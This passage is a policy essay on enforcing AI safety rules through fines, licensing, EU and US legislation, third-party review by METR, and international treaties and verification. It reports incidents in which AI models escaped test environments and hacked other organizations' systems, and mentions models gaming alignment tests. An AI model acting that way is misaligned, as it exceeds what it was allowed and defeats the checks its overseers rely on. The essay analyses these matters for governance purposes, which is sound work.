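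A government could therefore save money by hiring few inspectors and imposing enormous fines, but large fines do more harm to the innocent firms that inspectors sometimes fine by mistake. A mistaken fine of $40 million would wipe out nearly six years of what an honest firm gains from avoiding the race. Better detection makes smaller fines possible, so it also protects honest firms.

A fine can't take more money than a company has. Suppose a developer believes that a secret training run would raise its chance of winning a $2 trillion prize by one percentage point. The run is then worth $20 billion to the developer. With a 20% chance of detection, only a fine above $100 billion would deter it. But if paying $50 billion would bankrupt the developer, a larger fine would deter it no more than a $50 billion one.

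Fines also come too late to prevent the harm. A fine can help pay to clean a stream that a factory has poisoned, but if a developer loses control of an AI system that then causes a catastrophe, the damage may be irreparable and there may be no court left to impose the fine. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety rules set in advance work better than lawsuits when the people who cause harm can't pay for all of it or are likely to escape being sued.

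For this reason, some proposals would let the government stop a developer before it acts, and the strictest would require a license first, as drug companies need approval before they sell a medicine. Training a model without a license would itself be a violation, so an inspector would have to find the project but wouldn't have to prove that it would have done harm.

The disadvantage is that safe models have to wait along with dangerous ones. If a regulator reviews 20 models a year and takes two months over each, it causes a total of 40 months of delay, even if only one model is dangerous. That would be excessive for software that recommends loans, because a bank can correct a mistake and compensate the customer. The delay is much easier to justify if the dangerous model could have killed a great many people.

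If permission is meant to prevent incidents that happen before a model's release, it would also have to cover training and testing. OpenAI's models infiltrated Hugging Face during testing, before release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which versions of Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during evaluations in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A regulator that could block only a model's release would have been too late in every case. Covering training and testing would require officials to make decisions about research.

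### Who could stop a model

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task), restrict their access to the European market, and fine the companies that provide them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

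A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million. If it had a 20% chance of being caught, the average cost of a violation would be €120 million, so the fine alone wouldn't deter a violation worth more than that. Under competition law, the same company could pay up to €2 billion for agreeing with its rivals to delay a dangerous model. The power to keep a model out of the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

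The United States has only proposals at the federal level. The main House bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two committees on July 23, 2026.

According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents. The government would license independent verifiers, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one to keep assessing whether it was controlling catastrophic risk. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. PRIA, a website that summarizes legislation, puts the threshold for the largest developers at $5 billion in revenue. It also reports that the Commerce Secretary could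 suspend a model in an emergency, and that anyone who defied the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison.

A civil penalty of ten million dollars is small for a company with billions in revenue. An executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the criminal penalty may deter violations that the civil one would not.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) described the bill as a reworking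 of the FRONTIER Act, tougher on some points and more lenient on others.

Senators have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), drawing on a Reuters story in September, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

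Amodei's outline of November 2026 is the only one of these that explicitly includes a waiting period for automated AI research.

| Law or proposal | Who inspects | What triggers action | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | The Commission, or experts it appoints | A suspected violation, or a serious risk across the EU | The Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers, whom the developer hires | An imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary |
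| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators, who need no license | An imminent catastrophic risk that the government can prove | A court, at the government's request |
| Senate draft | Undecided | A judgment that a model is unsafe | The government, though the company can challenge it in court |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers, and evaluators who work inside the laboratory | Risky training, or a much stronger model, which starts a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | The government |

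These proposals differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's bill, the government must first prove imminent danger, so the developer can carry on while the evidence is unclear. Under a licensing system, the developer must wait until it can show that its model is safe. A fixed waiting period requires neither side to prove anything, which is a considerable advantage while the science is poor.

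"Imminent" is a difficult standard for a regulator to meet. A developer could gradually lose the ability to understand its own research even when no particular catastrophe is close. An emergency power would not cover that case, so it can't replace a rule that requires constant human oversight.

The American bills would also override state laws to some extent. Rep. Obernolte's office argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. One real benefit is that all the companies in the country would compete under the same rule. But a weak national law that replaces stronger state laws could leave the public with less protection. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic replied that this part was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

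### Would anybody notice?

All these calculations depend on the chance of detection, which nobody knows for a frontier laboratory. The best evidence comes from METR, an American nonprofit that assesses AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An organization that works inside several competitors could be especially useful in an assurance problem, because it can tell each of them whether the others are keeping their promises without revealing anyone's secrets.

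METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

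They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who relied on the public report would have had too favorable an impression of the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November. This time METR had a large amount of unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. Disagreements like this matter a great deal if a legal duty starts at the threshold, because without an outside review the company would decide for itself when the duty began.

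METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, but its criticism may have some effect. In May 2026, METR published its original review of an earlier risk report and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report accordingly (METR, 2026).

METR's access has also improved. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun using its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk team. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they have company computers and a place to work, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

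Before this arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges pointed out that METR had disclosed its staff's strong social ties to employees of AI companies, with whom it shares a building. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could end its access at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks, but those officials have legal powers over the bank.

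METR's reviews were critical enough to suggest that its staff can disagree with their friends in public. The complaint about revocable access is harder to answer, and only a law guaranteeing access would fully resolve it. The FRONTIER Act would partly address it by requiring the largest developers to have a verifier and by restricting conflicts of interest. Each developer would still choose and hire its verifier, whereas Valencia's farmers share a guard.

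Having too few staff is also a serious problem, because there is so much to read. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found only three of the four incidents it later disclosed. It discovered the fourth, which had happened in January, while assembling records for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. Six people working full time would need almost 13 years to divide those 9.2 million records among themselves and spend one minute on each.

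METR's involvement therefore led to the discovery of an incident before its staff had read the records. But the larger search depended on the company's own AI model. Inspectors who must rely on that model should test it with planted incidents, as bank inspectors can test a loan reviewer with planted errors.

Even a large staff would struggle to verify some claims about safety. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests. She also noted that companies rarely make claims precise enough for outsiders to confirm or refute.

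Automating a laboratory's work can make the laboratory harder to police, because it leaves fewer employees who may notice violations that inspectors miss. Suppose 50 people know about a violation, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If AI agents do most of the work and only five people know, the chance is about 5%. The fine needed to deter a firm that gains $2 million by cheating would then rise from about $5 million to about $40 million.

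Former employees have spoken out, though often about the industry in general. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety" and announced a move to METR. Such moves give METR expertise but add to the ties that worry Gyges. A public departure like this is less useful to an enforcer than a report of a particular violation, which an employee may be afraid to make. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and a national law that overrode it would need to replace that protection.

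Enforcers depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission may have no power over the stage of development at which these incidents occurred.

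The Commission also has to avoid discouraging disclosure. Suppose a company would be fined €100 million for an incident it reports, and has a 20% chance of being caught if it hides one. Hiding the incident costs less on average unless the fine for hiding is more than €500 million. Competition authorities address this problem by not fining the first member of a cartel to confess, which is how Daimler avoided a fine. An AI regulator could similarly fine companies lightly for incidents they report promptly. It should also require them to search for incidents, because they can't report incidents they haven't found.

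### When punishment slows the wrong companies

Good detection doesn't help if the rule punishes something worth doing. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modeled races in which skipping safety precautions is sometimes best for all the competitors. Two companies race for a prize. Skipping precautions is faster, but a winner that skipped them may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

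In one of the paper's examples, a careless company works 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 100 for each round of careful work. Apart from some small costs and revenues, two careful companies get 50 each per round. If only one company is careless, it wins the whole prize sooner, so it gets 150 per round multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disaster, and the careful company gets almost nothing.

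| Chance of disaster | Result for a company that is careless alone | Result for each if both are careless | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 60 | Both gain by being careless |
| 50% | 75 | 37.5 | Trap |
| 70% | 45 | 22.5 | Assurance problem |
| 90% | 15 | 7.5 | Assurance problem |

Han and colleagues assumed that companies tend to copy whichever strategy is succeeding. On that assumption, carelessness spreads when the chance of disaster is below about 78%, but it leaves the companies worse off only when the chance is above about 33%. They therefore need a regulator only when the chance is between about 33% and 78%. At 70%, each company would be careful if it were sure the other would be too. But a company that is careful while the other is careless gets almost nothing, so the model predicts that they will mostly be careless.

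A regulator that successfully punishes carelessness when the risk is 20% reduces each company's result from 60 to 50. Regulators can easily make this mistake because nobody can measure the risk of a new technology well at the start. By the time people understand its effects, it may be too late to control it.

The paper's alternative is a voluntary commitment. Two companies can agree to be careful, and a company that breaks the agreement faces a penalty that slows it down. The penalty can come from an outside institution or from the other company, which loses some speed by imposing it. A company that refuses to commit faces no penalty, however careless it is.

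A company may still have good reason to commit, because the others are careful only toward those that commit. When the risk is 50%, a company that refuses will meet a careless opponent and get 37.5, while two that commit and keep their word get 50 each. When the risk is 20%, refusing leads to 60 each, so neither commits and the regulator has nothing to punish. The companies decide whether to commit according to the risk, and no one has to estimate it for them. Han and colleagues found that, in the range where regulation is needed, such commitments made companies substantially safer than punishment alone did, and that they avoided slowing useful work elsewhere.

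But the model includes only what happens to the companies. In it, a disaster destroys the careless company's gains and hurts nobody else, so a 20% chance of disaster can be worth taking. If the disaster were a catastrophe for the public, that chance would be intolerable, and honestly refusing to commit would not excuse a company for taking it. The threat that makes companies commit, which is to race against anyone who refuses, would also be dangerous. The model is therefore a good argument for voluntary commitments where companies bear their own losses, as they do when a product fails, but it gives little support for leaving catastrophic risks to choice.

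A government could still borrow the idea of penalizing broken promises. The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and a law could fine any that fail. On its own, such a law would make other companies reluctant to sign anything. It would work better if developers that hadn't signed had to meet a stricter legal standard, so that refusing gave them no advantage.

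A later paper, *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), examined private inspectors of the kind companies would hire under the FRONTIER Act. Its model suggests that a government shouldn't reward inspectors only for catching violations. Companies behave well when they expect a thorough inspection, so thorough inspectors would catch little, earn little and stop improving their methods. The paper recommends paying inspectors regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. To do that, the government needs a way to learn what they missed, such as occasionally sending a second team to repeat an inspection.

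## Enforcing the rule between states

An American law can make every developer in the United States wait before using a new model, but it doesn't bind developers in China, and no government has authority over both countries. Hobbes thought kings lived in a state of nature toward one another, watching each other like gladiators with weapons drawn. He didn't propose a sovereign over them. He thought their subjects could still work in peace behind defended borders, so the kings' quarrels caused less misery than a war among individuals would.

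No authority above states can compel them to keep an agreement, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning each party must be better off keeping it than breaking it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) examined how much such agreements can achieve. He was writing about shared natural resources, but his reasoning applies to any collective action problem between states.

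### Why a voluntary pact stops at four

Suppose the ten firms in the original trap are ten states, each deciding whether to let AI research run without human review. With the same gain of 3 and loss of 1, four states get −6 each if they hold back while the other six race, compared with −7 each if all ten race.

Each of the four states does better to stay in the agreement than to leave it. If one left, the other three would get −7 each by holding back, which is no better than if everyone raced, so they would stop holding back too. The payoff of the state that left would then fall from −6 to −7.

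A fifth state would get −5 if it joined. If it stays out, the four still have reason to hold back, and the fifth gets −3. It therefore stays out, and so do the other five. The pact stops at four of the ten states, although each would get zero if all ten joined.

Barrett used one model of this kind, in which countries decide whether to sign, and another in which they deal with one another indefinitely. In both, treaties could do little when many countries shared the resource. The ten-state example also shows something less obvious. When racing does more damage, fewer states are needed to make restraint worthwhile, so more of them can leave it to the others:

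| Cost to each state when one state races | Result for each if all race | Size of the pact | Result for each member | Result for each outsider | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1 | 8 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 1 | −7 | 4 | −6 | −3 | 40% |
| 2 | −17 | 2 | −16 | −13 | 20% |

A large membership is a poor measure of an agreement's success. Countries had negotiated more than 140 environmental agreements among three or more countries by 1991, according to the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, but a government will readily sign a promise to do what it had planned to do anyway.

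The model is too pessimistic about AI in one respect, because it assumes ten equal states. The United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI development, so a pact between those two could remove most of the danger for a while. But any third state that wanted to catch up would then face much less competition.

### Late detection and decisive leads

States deal with one another year after year, so a state that cheats now can lose the others' cooperation later. Suppose all ten states are holding back, and they abandon restraint for good once they discover that any state has cheated. The cheating state gains 2 in each round until the others find out, and loses 7 in every round after that.

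How much the later losses matter depends on the government's patience. Let d be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a gain next year counts for nine-tenths as much as the same gain today. If the others take m rounds to discover the cheating, those rounds have a share of 1 − dᵐ in the total weight of all rounds, and the later ones have the remaining dᵐ. Cheating doesn't pay if the weighted gain is no more than the weighted loss:

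2(1 − dᵐ) ≤ 7dᵐ, which simplifies to dᵐ ≥ 2/9.

If each round is a year, a government with a d of 0.9 will comply even if the others would take 14 years to catch it cheating. With a d of 0.5, perhaps because it expects to lose power soon, it will comply only if the others can catch it within two years. A government with a d of 0.2 will cheat even if the others would catch it after one year.

The fourteen-year figure assumes that the other states can still hurt a cheat once they discover it. But a government might expect secret research to put it permanently ahead. Suppose that after discovery it has an even chance of gaining 7 in every round, whatever the others do, and otherwise loses 7 a round as before. Those rounds are then worth zero on average, the same as if it had complied, and it has also gained 2 a round before discovery. It will therefore cheat however patient it is. If its chance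 of winning is three in four, a patient government has more reason to cheat than an impatient one.

Quick detection is therefore doubly useful. It shortens the period in which cheating pays, and it gives the cheat less time to get ahead.

The threat to end restraint for good is also hard to believe. If one state cheats, the other nine get −1 each by continuing to restrain themselves without it and −7 by racing, so they'll be tempted to continue. Barrett's repeated model deals with this by considering only agreements that are renegotiation-proof, meaning the parties would never all prefer to cancel a punishment when the time came to impose it.

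A threat of punishment is more credible if the punishers gain from carrying it out. For example, two states could resume racing for a few rounds while the state that cheated holds back to earn readmission. The two would get 3 − 2 = 1 each, but the seven states that had done nothing wrong would get −2, the same as the cheat. That might be acceptable for a fishery, but it would be reckless to punish a dangerous AI project by starting two more.

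### Making it expensive to stay out

Members could instead penalize outsiders through trade. In the ten-state trap, a state's payoff is always 2 higher outside a lasting pact than inside it, so a penalty of more than 2 would bring everyone in. If each member's boycott lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.6, the four original members together impose a penalty of 2.4. A fifth state then joins, which increases the penalty on the remaining five, and they join too. If each boycott lowers the payoff by only 0.4, four members aren't enough to bring in a fifth, and the pact needs six members before the rest will join.

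The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, by phasing out chemicals once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Members may not trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. It took effect only after countries that used at least two-thirds of the chemicals had ratified it, so the boycott was large from the start. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has almost stopped producing the worst of the chemicals.

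But the boycott wasn't the only reason. Rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change and gave them ten more years to make it. Manufacturers expected to be able to sell substitutes. American officials had also calculated that the United States, the largest user, would benefit from cutting its own use even if nobody else did, mostly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. It was therefore not in a trap. By contrast, a government that gives up the most capable AI can't buy a harmless substitute that is equally powerful.

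Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, although no country admitted to making it. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists took about six years to notice the increase even though anybody could sample the chemical, and a similar delay would be far too long for a rule on AI.

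The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that countries form a climate club. Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, without a penalty for staying out, countries did little more than they would have done alone. A modest tariff produced a large and stable club when the carbon price was moderate, but it no longer worked well when the price was high, because staying out saved a country more than the tariff cost it.

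A limit on AI is more like a high carbon price, because a government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage won't abandon the race to avoid a tariff of a few percent. Nordhaus's results also come only from simulation, since no group of countries has yet tried his uniform tariff.

Barrett (2008) argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A boycott also reduces members' own trade, so outsiders may doubt that members will carry it out. It may seem illegitimate because outsiders never agreed to the rule they are being punished for breaking.

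Advanced chips might be a better inducement than ordinary trade, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. The United States already restricts their sale to China. After President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license. The Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions that week, including for overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

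These restrictions are meant to keep the United States ahead, but they make the same chips harder to use as a penalty, because the United States can't threaten to withhold chips it already withholds. It would have to offer China better chips in return for joining an agreement, and so give up part of its lead. The restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to do so, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States has some time left to make the offer.

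### A draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

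Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, the 16 would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one, so a hidden cluster of that size is not much of a threat.

Better training methods would change that. The paper cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the 16 chips could train it in two weeks. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. The paper describes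 this as practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

This part of the plan would work less well now, because AI agents do some of the research and interviewing the few people who supervise them would reveal little. The paper warns that limits on training won't be enough once a model exists that can substantially automate AI development. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which requires much more intrusive inspections. OpenAI's automated research intern suggests that such a model is close, if one doesn't already exist.

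The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit others. Violators and outsiders would face export controls and economic sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a dangerous project. The paper acknowledges disadvantages, including giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It also says the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

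A state could also leave the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest precedent. START was to last 15 years, and either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, and accused the United States of violating it.

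Six months is a short time to build many missiles, but a developer with enough chips could train a new model in that time. The institute's researchers recognize the danger of leaving the chips intact. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the researchers rejected this option because people would lose the AI they already use. A compromise would be to keep the largest data centers under foreign inspection for several years after a state gives notice of withdrawal.

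### Counting chips and watching people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, sets out six layers of verification that inspectors could use to check what a data center is doing. Some are on the chips, some are in separate equipment, and some rely on people. A chip could keep a signed record of each job it runs. Devices on the network could copy some of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether the results matched. Sensors could measure the electricity a building uses, and inspectors could compare it with the work the owner has declared. Employees could report violations that the equipment missed.

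Several imperfect methods can be effective together. If each of the six had a 30% chance of exposing a violation within a year, and all worked independently, a cheat would have a 0.7⁶, or about 12%, chance of escaping them all. But the methods may not be independent, because the government that controls the building also controls the people who work in it, and might defeat several methods at once. Engineers also haven't yet built some of the equipment, or tested it against a state trying hard to fool it.

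Human oversight is much harder to verify than computing power. Chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from a few factories, while a reviewer's attention leaves no comparable trace. A bank regulator can plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, but no government is likely to let a rival plant errors in its weapons or its best laboratory.

Some oversight rules would be easier to check from abroad. Foreign inspectors could watch a drill in which a developer halts a training run. They could also check a required wait, but this would be harder because the chips would still be serving customers. Inspectors would need records that showed whether a new model was answering customers' questions or designing its successor.

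Limits on computing power can also give people more time to understand each new model before the next one arrives. Complying with the limits wouldn't prove that anybody used the time well, so each country would still need its own inspectors to check.

### A person in the chain of command

The United States and China have found it easiest to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. The statement provided for no inspections or penalties, and it may not have needed any. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was a false alarm. A government that let a computer make that judgment would risk its own destruction, so it has good reason to keep a person in charge whatever its rivals do.

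That reason is weaker for ordinary weapons, where the situation is much closer to a trap. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that needs a person's approval may be useless, while one that chooses its own targets can carry on. An army that insists on approval could lose to one that doesn't, and most of the people endangered by a drone's mistakes are on the other side or are civilians.

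The agreement that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting also covers these weapons, at least in part. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it didn't mention an agreement about military decisions. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

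Even on Bessent's account, a general could approve an offensive and then leave software to choose thousands of targets. "Major" and "involved" would both need definitions. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, since a software update may be the only difference. Investigators could examine records of past strikes, but only if the army that carried them out kept accurate ones and handed them over.

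At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications. Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Although the summit produced no major breakthroughs, analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that by November the plans for the dialogue included sharing AI testing methods.

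A hotline is most useful when neither side wants a fight. If an American AI agent broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick call could persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Shared tests could help with an assurance problem. But neither gives a government that wants to race a reason to stop. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

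Talks among many countries have moved more slowly. A United Nations conference on weapons in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, with no binding rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed such negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for the failure to start formal negotiations.

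States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Supporters of a ban could leave and write their own treaty, as the opponents of landmines did in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, and many destroyed their stockpiles, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they feared an attack by Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons that left out the main military powers could lose the same countries for the same reason.

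### Two classes of member

A pact between the leading states might work better than a treaty without them, but other states could overtake its members. The institute's researchers estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years. That is long enough for much safety work, but the two would eventually have to bind everyone else to the limit or resume development.

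The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tried to bind the rest of the world by creating two classes of member. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them. Every other member promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they could expect help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't fully explain the difference, because some countries relied on American protection instead of building their own weapons. The treaty also failed to bind several of the states that most wanted the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

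A similar AI treaty might let the United States and China keep their most capable models and forbid anyone else to build models as capable. This would be stable as long as the two countries could control the supply of chips. But it would not meet the requirement of equal terms, and other countries could reasonably suspect that the two cared more about their lead than about safety.

The institute's draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in this respect, because its limits on training would apply to the United States and China as well. It is less fair about who makes decisions, because those two countries would start as the council's only members. The paper argues that a small council makes the agreement easier to change. India has more people than either country and would be no safer from a catastrophe, but it would have no vote unless the council admitted it.

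The draft would also put pressure on states that refuse to join. This may be justified if their projects endanger everyone else, but those states haven't agreed to it, so it isn't mutual coercion in Hardin's sense. Using force would be dangerous. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its weapons program in secret. An attack on a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

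To give outsiders more reason to join, the draft suggests offering members security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses. For a country with few doctors, a reliable supply of medical AI could be worth more than a small chance of building a frontier model. But the country would have to trust the leaders to keep supplying it after it had given up the means to build its own AI.

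A country asked to give up the chance to build advanced AI has some reason for doubt, given the history of the nuclear treaty. The five nuclear powers promised only to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline, and all five still have their weapons more than half a century later. The country could ask for deadlines, and for the United States and China to put their own data centers under inspection first.
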